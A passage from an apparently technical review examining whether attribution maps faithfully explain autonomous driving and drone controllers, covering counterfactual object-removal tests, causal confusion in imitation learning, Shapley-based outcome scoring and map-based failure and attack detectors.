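The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but its table shows three of the four as significant. The correlations are weak either way. The maps correctly identified the score as important, which is a success because few people would expect an agent to navigate by it. But they gave almost no indication of how badly the agent would play once the score changed.

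The third claim, that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies, was based on enemies seeming brighter in the saliency maps when they were close. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies nearer to the player or further away. The table gives the range of correlations between distance and saliency for the game's five enemies. If closeness made an enemy brighter, the correlations would be clearly negative.

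| Type of map | Ordinary play | After moving the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the enemy | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Blurring a region | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |

With the blurring method, close enemies were slightly brighter on the saliency map in ordinary play, but moving enemies had no consistent effect on their brightness. Someone watching the game could easily have noticed that close enemies were brighter and concluded that the agent was tracking them.

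This is the closest of the three cases to obstacle avoidance, but it doesn't show whether the maps were unfaithful. Atrey and colleagues did not report how the agent's moves changed with the enemy's distance. If the agent ignored distance, saliency shouldn't have changed with it either. A test on a drone would need to record the turn rate alongside the map.

They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but cannot be trusted to explain behaviour. Their evidence comes from two games and one type of agent, which chose among a few discrete moves and had no memory. They expect the approach to carry over to other image-based agents, but warn that repeated changes would work poorly on agents that remember earlier frames. An engineer testing a drone controller with memory, such as CMRL, should therefore restart the flight for each change.

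### Learning to brake from the brake light

Letting the model act matters most when a spurious cue results from the model's own commands. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined networks that learn to drive from recordings. One network's view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other's is the same view with the dashboard hidden.

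Both networks match the recordings well. But the first has learned to brake when the light is on, and on the road the light comes on only after the car brakes. When a pedestrian steps out, the light is off, so the car keeps going. An engineer could discover this dependence by switching the light on and off in recorded images, and could see how serious it is by letting the network drive the car.

The brake light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also cite results from networks that learned to drive in a realistic video game. One network received the car's past path and the other did not. The network with the path predicted held-out recordings better (perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when driving, it had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38 on average) and needed more interventions (2.94 against 1.30). The collision counts varied widely. De Haan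 and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the network treated an effect as a cause, although the comparison doesn't show which part of the history was responsible.

In their own experiments, they used two simple control tasks and three Atari games, including a racing game. They added the previous action to the network's input; in the games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks again predicted the recordings almost perfectly, but many performed much worse when they had to act.

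To find the false cue, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could work with any subset of its inputs switched off. They let it act with different subsets and used the total reward to decide which inputs to keep. This method identified the true causes within tens of trials on the two control tasks. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number.

This method needs inputs that correspond to separate things in the scene. To apply it to images, the researchers first had to compress each frame into 30 or 50 factors, and they tested this only where they had added the cue themselves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) makes the same criticism and studies networks that infer their previous action from past observations.

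In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for false cues by changing a task's starting state, without asking an expert for more demonstrations. They tested this on two small control systems. A drone engineer could do the same in a simulator, starting flights at unusual speeds or angles to break the link between an obstacle and whatever normally accompanies it.

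None of these methods needs an attribution map, although a map could suggest what to switch off.

### Removing cars and pedestrians

Recent driving studies apply the same idea to road users. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between a model's apparent focus and the effect of removing objects. It uses PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of nearby objects instead of a camera image. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed each object in turn and recomputed the plan.

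They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or moved the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average. These thresholds are high because merely reordering the list of objects can alter PlanT's plan. They then tested whether the planner's attention weights identified the same objects. The results below use weights summed across the whole network.

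| Scene | Relevant objects found, if there was one | Relevant objects found, if there were two | Picks that were relevant, if the method picked one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, straight road | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight road | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| One lane, near an intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, near an intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

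The percentages of relevant objects found come from a lenient cut-off and those in the last column from a strict one, so no single cut-off achieves both. PlanT's attention tended to focus on the car directly ahead. At one intersection, it singled out a car that was leaving and missed another crossing the planner's path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT learned this pattern from the rule-based driver it was trained to imitate, which sets its speed by the vehicle in front.

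Some of the false alarms may be real but smaller effects, since a car that changed the planned speed by 1.5 metres per second counted as irrelevant. The study also examined attention weights and recomputed single plans without letting the car drive on. But its design would transfer easily to attribution maps. An engineer could rank the objects in a camera image by their share of a SHAP map and compare that ranking with the effect of removing each one.

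Removing one object at a time can miss objects that affect the decision, as the either-cue controller showed. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) gives a driving scene with two objects in which this procedure would rate both as irrelevant.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six released driving models on real images. They erased a pedestrian from each frame, filled the gap with generated background and compared the models' plans for the original and edited frames. A separate detector found the pedestrian in every original frame and in 8.5 per cent of the edited ones. The edits are still pixel changes, but they resemble a change of scene far more than a grey patch does.

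The researchers ran 246 scenes at the recorded speed and at two artificial ones. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of the person. When the model was shown the pedestrian, it avoided them in only 15 of these cases, or 1.9 per cent. The researchers counted a response as avoidance only if the plan moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance.

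A response could also go in the wrong direction. At the recorded speed, the plan moved in 121 cases, away from the pedestrian in 43 and closer in 42. A heat map that marked the pedestrian might be faithful in all 121, but many readers would take it to mean that the car was giving way. On a second set of images, making them look like night moved every model's plans further than removing the pedestrian did.

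The 1.9 per cent is enough to show that responding to a pedestrian and avoiding one need separate tests. It does not estimate how often these models would avoid someone on the road, because no car acted on the models' plans, an artificial speed may conflict with a model's other inputs, and one of the six models was trained only in simulation. The study also did not compute attribution maps.

Some driving models also state a reason for their plan in words. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that the model names, then runs the model again to see whether the stated reason and the trajectory change. The same procedure would work for the brightest object on a heat map, but no drone study appears to have tried it.

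### Scoring inputs by how the task ends

Most attribution methods explain one command, but an engineer may care more about whether the drone arrives safely. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, score inputs by their effect on the final result. They studied OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot arm using two cameras, the arm's own position and a written instruction. Their method has four steps:

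1. Record one successful run and divide it into phases at the points where the arm's movements change.
2. Treat each type of input in each phase as a separate player, such as "wrist camera, phase 2".
3. Replace some players' inputs with a neutral value and run the whole task again from the same start, so that the robot sees the results of its altered movements.
4. Calculate Shapley values, with the chance of completing the task as the payoff.

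They applied this method to 30 simulated manipulation tasks. In 25 of them, the most important type of input changed from one phase to the next. They checked the scores by deletion and insertion. For deletion, they removed the highest-ranked inputs and measured how much success was lost, so a larger deletion score is better here. For insertion, they kept only the highest-ranked inputs and measured how much success returned.

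| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Success lost when removing one player at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the robot's action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

IMPACT-VLA did clearly better than ranking inputs by their immediate effect on the action. This comparison is the relevant one for ordinary attribution maps, which also explain immediate outputs. However, the test favours IMPACT-VLA, because its scores estimate the same quantity that the test measures, with the same replacement values. Removing one input at a time and measuring the change in the final result gave a deletion score that was not clearly different from IMPACT-VLA's.

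The reruns also showed that a later input can substitute for an earlier one. Among pairs of inputs that seemed to overlap, the later input raised the chance of success by 0.025 when the earlier one was intact and by 0.082 when the earlier one was missing. Similarly, a drone could miss a tree from far away but still recognise it close up. A map of the distant frame would then be little help in predicting whether the drone would crash.

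Kim and Park score whole types of input, not regions of an image. Their scores can indicate that the wrist camera mattered in phase 2, but not which object in its view mattered. They also tested only one model, in simulation, and did not test obstacle avoidance. Using objects as the players and collisions as the result would adapt the method to a drone, but it would take many runs. With 128 random orderings, five phases and four players per phase, one task needs 2,688 runs.

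*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) provides the theory for scores of this kind. In one of its examples, a driver at a junction turns left on seeing a road sign and right otherwise, and both routes are equally short. The sign gets a large Shapley value for the decision to turn left but zero for performance, because the driver would arrive just as soon without it.

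Their framework, SVERL, calculates the second score by letting the agent act with some features hidden. For a set C of visible features, the payoff is

$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t+1}\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

where s is the situation to be explained, r is the reward at each step, and γ sets how much later rewards count. In the local version, the agent lacks the hidden features only in situation s. In the global version, it lacks them everywhere. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate three things that such scores can explain: the agent's behaviour, the outcome, and the agent's prediction of the outcome. He and colleagues' drone scores explain behaviour. A tree with a large score for the turn rate may have had no effect on whether the drone arrived.

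SVERL can credit features that the model ignores, which is a drawback for finding spurious cues. Beechey and colleagues criticise earlier work, including a drone study by He and colleagues, for assuming that features are independent, and they use conditional filling instead. As with conditional SHAP, this would give the tree half the credit for the shadow-only controller's safe flight.

The 2023 experiments were small enough to calculate Shapley values exactly. The largest was a version of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the values instead and adds a correction so that they still satisfy completeness. For camera images, Beechey and colleagues suggest scoring groups of features, which would again require someone to decide which features to group.

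### A test on a cloudy day

The following example is invented. Two drones with colour cameras fly at 2 metres per second towards a tree 4 metres away. One has the either-cue controller, which turns at 20 degrees per second if it detects a tree or a shadow, and the other has the shadow-only controller. In sunshine, both turn at the same rate, and SHAP with conditional filling assigns 5 each to the tree and the shadow for both controllers.

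The engineer now switches off the shadow.

| Scene | Either-cue controller | Shadow-only controller |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with its shadow | Turns at 20, passes the tree | Turns at 20, passes the tree |
| Tree without a shadow | Turns at 20, passes the tree | Flies straight on, hits the tree after 2 seconds |
| Shadow of a tree outside the view | Turns at 20 for no reason | Turns at 20 for no reason |
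| Neither | Flies straight on | Flies straight on |

If the either-cue drone keeps turning, it will be about 1.6 metres to one side after covering the 4 metres. One extra flight per drone distinguishes two controllers whose heat maps were identical in sunlight. The test with only the shadow also shows that both controllers wrongly swerve when nothing is in the way.

Conditional SHAP would distinguish the controllers if the engineer applied it to the cloudy frame. With the training data unchanged, the tree would score 15 and the missing shadow −5 for the either-cue controller, compared with 5 and −15 for the shadow-only one. But an engineer who has that frame can compare the controllers' commands directly, which are 20 and 0. The tree would also have a positive score for the shadow-only controller just before it crashes.

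A trained network needs more runs than these two invented controllers, because its commands vary with position, speed and background. A reasonable set for one suspected cue would be:

1. **Original scene.** Repeat the flight from slightly different starting points to measure the normal variation.
2. **No tree and no shadow.** This tests whether the drone was responding to the tree or anything that came with it.
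3. **Tree without its shadow.** Switch off this one shadow and leave the lighting alone. Then repeat with full overcast lighting, which also changes the colours and contrast.
4. **Shadow without its tree.** Hide the tree from the camera but let it cast a shadow.
5. **Mirrored scene.** The turn and the highlight should both change sides, including any goal direction that the network receives.
6. **A control object.** Remove something of similar size that the map left dark. If this changes the flight as much as removing the tree does, the map has missed something.

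Before flying, the engineer should write down what the map predicts for each scene. For each flight, the engineer should then record the first command, the closest distance to an obstacle and whether the drone crashed. The first command tests the map directly, since the map explains the model's output for a single frame. The other two measurements show whether an error in that command matters or the drone corrects it later.

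The list contains seven scenes, counting the overcast repeat. If a drone completes 60 independent flights in one of them without a crash, the engineer can be about 95 per cent confident that its crash rate there is below 5 per cent. Testing all seven scenes would take 420 flights, or less than two hours of simulated flying if each flight lasts about 14 seconds, the average in He and colleagues' study. The result holds only for simulated shadows. A few supervised flights past a real tree, in sun and under cloud, would test whether it also holds for real ones.

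## Whether attribution maps predict crashes, errors and attacks

Some researchers use attribution maps to warn of failures by checking whether the maps look different before a model makes a mistake. Such a warning can work even when the map highlights the wrong part of the image. For example, a drone might crash more often in dense forest, where its maps might also be more spread out. Spread-out maps would then predict crashes whether or not they highlighted the trees the drone was responding to.

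### Early detectors of steering errors and attacks

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained one network to predict another's steering errors from saliency maps alone. The steering network was a version of PilotNet that had learned from 54,000 frames. The researchers made VisualBackProp maps of its frames and used them to train the predicting network, which had the same design. They counted an error of more than five degrees as unsafe.

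The predictor trained on attribution maps caught 42 per cent of unsafe errors at steering angles below 30 degrees, 56 per cent between 30 and 60 degrees, and 68 per cent between 60 and 90. A predictor trained on the camera images caught 18, 51 and 68 per cent, so the maps helped most at small steering angles. Mohseni and colleagues call their results preliminary and give no false-alarm rate, which matters because a predictor that issued a warning for every frame would also catch every error.

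The result is also weak evidence that the maps marked the causes of the steering, because VisualBackProp ignores the final steering layers. The second network only had to learn which patterns of activity in the earlier layers tended to accompany large errors.

Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used SHAP to detect adversarial attacks on a simulated drone. An adversarial attack makes small changes to a network's input, chosen to alter its output without a person noticing. This one changed the drone's depth images, and the share of runs the drone completed fell from 80 per cent to 35 per cent. Hickling and colleagues instead compare the 35 per cent with 97 per cent, but the drone reached that figure with a safety aid that was switched off during the attacks. The aid steered it away from obstacles whose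 positions they had entered by hand.

Hickling and colleagues' first detector received Deep SHAP maps of the turn rate for the five most recent depth images. It correctly classified 80 per cent of 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 attacked inputs. They suspect that it missed attacks that hardly changed the command. Computing the maps took between 13 and 21 seconds per decision, far too slow for use in flight.

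The second detector used 48 SHAP values from a hidden layer, tracked over ten time steps. It reached about 91 per cent accuracy, and computing the values took about 0.02 seconds. These values do not correspond to places in the image, so the better detector did not use an attribution map.

Neither detector has a published false-alarm rate. The first made 400 errors on 2,000 inputs, so it could have raised false alarms on between 0 and 40 per cent of the ordinary inputs. There is also no comparison with a detector trained directly on the depth images, which would show whether SHAP added anything. Deep SHAP's scores depend on how far each pixel is from its reference value, so the attack's noise could appear in the map simply because it was in the image.

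### Warnings while a simulated car drives

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tested map-based warnings in closed loop. The steering network DAVE-2, which is similar in design to PilotNet, drove a car around a simulated track. The car left the track 349 times because of bad weather, darkness or faults the researchers deliberately introduced into the network or its training.

They made a SmoothGrad map of each frame and reduced it to a single number in one of three ways:

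- the map's average brightness
- the change in average brightness since the previous frame
- the error when a second network, trained on maps from normal driving, tried to reproduce the map.

The system issued a warning when the score passed a threshold set to allow about 5 per cent false alarms in normal sunny driving. On average across warnings one, two and three seconds ahead, the change in brightness caught 99 per cent of failures and the reproduction error caught 96 per cent, but only 44 per cent of the warnings were correct with either score. SelfOracle, a monitor that checks only whether the camera image is unusual, caught 86 per cent of failures, and 31 per cent of its warnings were correct.

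ThirdEye no longer outperformed SelfOracle in a second comparison. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) retested both monitors on 265 failures from the same collection of simulations, this time using each recording's actual frame rate. Two of the three researchers had worked on ThirdEye. They also tested ensembles, groups of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. An ensemble issues a warning when its networks' steering predictions diverge.

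| Monitor | What it measures | Failures caught | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | Change in the map's average brightness | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | How unusual the camera image is | 79% | 60% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | Disagreement about steering | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | Disagreement about steering | 94% | 96% |

ThirdEye still caught more failures than SelfOracle, but it raised so many false alarms that it scored 66 to SelfOracle's 75 on a combined measure that favours catching failures. Grewal and colleagues also report that ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles. An ensemble is therefore the better first choice for an engineer who only wants a warning, although it requires training several networks, and disagreement between them doesn't explain anything about the image.

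The maps did better when the network was at fault. When deliberately damaged networks drove in normal sunshine, ThirdEye caught 95 per cent of failures and SelfOracle 57 per cent. SelfOracle had little to detect because the camera images looked normal until the car began to drive badly. A gradient map also depends on the network's weights, so damage to them can change the map even when the image looks normal.

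This advantage may be partly due to how the researchers counted false alarms. Both papers describe counting them on normal runs, which used the undamaged network. If a damaged network's maps were unusual throughout its drive, ThirdEye would issue a warning before every failure without adding a single false alarm. It would then be good at detecting a bad network but poor at picking the moment when the car was about to leave the track. (Both papers also state that precision comes from abnormal conditions, so the exact procedure is unclear.)

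### Planned collisions in recorded drives

In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang and colleagues studied three car planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. They first ranked regions across all six camera images. Let ŷ be the original trajectory, ŷ(S) the trajectory when only the regions in S are visible, and ŷ(V∖S) the trajectory when those regions are hidden. The score of the set S is

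$$F(S)=-\lambda_1\lVert \hat y(S)-\hat y\rVert+\lambda_2\lVert \hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\rVert$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. The first part measures whether the regions in S are sufficient, and the second whether they are necessary. The search works in four steps:

1. Divide the images into superpixels and merge neighbouring ones into groups.
2. Add one group at a time to S, always choosing the group that raises F(S) the most.
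3. Rank the superpixels within each group in the same way, with all the earlier groups already in S.
4. Give each superpixel a score equal to the amount by which it raised F(S).

They then took the absolute values of the scores and rescaled them to add up to 1 over all the pixels. From these shares, they calculated three statistics:

- **Entropy** is −Σ p log p, where p is a pixel's share. It is low when a few pixels have most of the attribution.
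- **Spatial variance** is the average squared distance of the attribution from its centre in each camera image.
- **The Gini coefficient** measures imbalance between cameras. It is 0 when all six have equal shares and rises as one camera's share grows.

Yang and colleagues expected plans to be riskier when the attribution was concentrated in a small area or one camera. Stocco and colleagues had expected nearly the opposite, that a network's attention scatters before a failure. The published results don't show which is right, because Yang and colleagues reversed signs where needed to make a larger value always mean more risk, and didn't report which ones they had reversed.

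The two measures of risk were the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, and whether the planned path would overlap an obstacle's recorded position. The tests were open loop, so no car followed the plans. A planner in a moving car would replan before the car reached the obstacle, so some of these predicted collisions might never happen.

For collisions, the reported measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen plan that collides has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen plan that doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1.

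| Information used to predict collisions | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three object-layout controls | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Three attribution statistics | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Layout controls and attribution | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Ten further scene controls | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Ten further controls and attribution | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The layout controls were the number of visible objects, how spread out they were, and how unevenly they were divided among the cameras. Yang and colleagues fitted the attribution statistics on 80 per cent of the scenes and tested them on the rest. The AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.78, so the signal does not come from memorising particular scenes.

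An AUROC of 0.77 is far too low for a usable alarm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans collide, and the scores of safe and colliding plans follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 20 per cent of the safe plans would catch about 6 of the 10 collisions and raise 198 false alarms. Yang and colleagues do not report how many plans collided, so readers cannot calculate from their AUROC what proportion of alarms would be false.

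Attribution was a weaker guide to trajectory error, with a rank correlation of about 0.30 for each planner, but it was more useful for finding the worst cases. In scenes not used for fitting, the 10 per cent of plans with the highest scores included 40 to 42 per cent of the plans with the largest errors, compared with 10 per cent by chance. About six in ten of these high-scoring plans were therefore not among the worst.

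The ten further controls included the car's own speed, the number of objects within five metres and the number of approaching vehicles. For BridgeAD and UniAD, they predicted collisions much better than the layout controls did. The car's speed alone had a correlation of 0.40 with UniAD's trajectory error, higher than that of all three attribution statistics together. Adding attribution to the ten controls raised their correlation with this error from 0.41 to 0.48.

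The AUROC of 0.48 for GenAD looks suspicious, because the car's speed alone had an AUROC of 0.65 and combining it with nine other measurements should not normally bring the result below chance. The fitting may have handled the controls badly, which would exaggerate how much attribution adds for this planner.

### Do more faithful maps give better warnings?

Yang and colleagues repeated the collision test with maps from RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of the images and scores each region by the model's outputs. The AUROC fell to 0.64 for BridgeAD, 0.65 for UniAD and 0.73 for GenAD, an average of 0.67. The collision signal therefore appears with more than one attribution method, but its strength depends on the method.

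They also ran deletion and insertion tests on 1,000 samples, comparing their method with RISE and EAGLE, which does a similar search without first merging superpixels into groups. Each cell gives the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better).

| Planner | RISE | Yang and colleagues' method | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.65, 0.42 | 0.77, 0.21 | 0.81, 0.15 |
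| UniAD | 0.74, 0.34 | 0.78, 0.15 | 0.88, 0.15 |
| GenAD | 0.59, 0.25 | 0.78, 0.11 | 0.84, 0.08 |

Their method beat RISE on every planner and came close to EAGLE in about a fifth to a quarter of the time. But the search directly optimises almost the same thing that the tests measure. Its goal is to maximise F(S) after each added region. The first part of F(S) is high when the insertion curve rises quickly, and the second is high when the deletion curve falls quickly. All three methods also used the same superpixels and fill as the tests. The win over RISE shows that the search works but is not independent evidence of faithfulness.

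RISE did worse on these tests and also gave weaker warnings, which fits the idea that faithful maps predict risk better. The evidence is thin, because RISE's insertion score was furthest behind on GenAD, the planner for which its AUROC came closest. Yang and colleagues did not make the obvious next check of trying to predict collisions from EAGLE's maps.

### What a good warning says about the map

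Most of these warning scores do not depend on where the bright regions are. Scrambling the pixels of every map in the same way would not affect the entropy, ThirdEye's average brightness, or its change between frames. Spatial variance does depend on how the pixels are arranged, but it could stay the same if a bright patch moved from a pedestrian to the sky. Maps could therefore highlight the wrong cause for every command and still produce the same warnings as correct maps.

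A crowded street may both spread out the attribution and make collisions more likely, so attribution would predict collisions even if the map reflected only the clutter. Yang and colleagues' controls answer part of this objection well. For BridgeAD and UniAD, adding their attribution statistics to the ten further controls raised the AUROC by about 0.1, which would not have happened if the statistics merely repeated the number and layout of objects. This is some evidence that the maps track how the planner responds and not just what is in front of it.

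The controls leave out darkness, rain and image texture, any of which could affect both the maps and the driving. Swapping maps between planners would be a more direct test. If UniAD's maps predicted BridgeAD's collisions as well as BridgeAD's own maps did, the signal would come mostly from the scene rather than the planner. Yang and colleagues do not report this test, although they had the maps and plans to run it. Even if a planner's own maps predicted its collisions clearly better, that would show only that the maps depend on the planner, not that they mark the right regions.

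A faithful map can also give no warning of a crash. When the shadow-only drone flies straight at a tree on a cloudy day, a faithful map would look like the map for an empty field, where the drone also flies straight on. A monitor that flags unusual maps would detect nothing before the crash.

Yang and colleagues' method is better suited to choosing which recorded frames to investigate. It takes about 3 to 21 minutes per sample, so it cannot run while a car is driving. But the 20 per cent of plans with the highest scores included 61 to 64 per cent of the plans with the largest errors. An engineer could start with the frames behind the highest-scoring plans, then remove individual objects from them to find out which ones change the plan.
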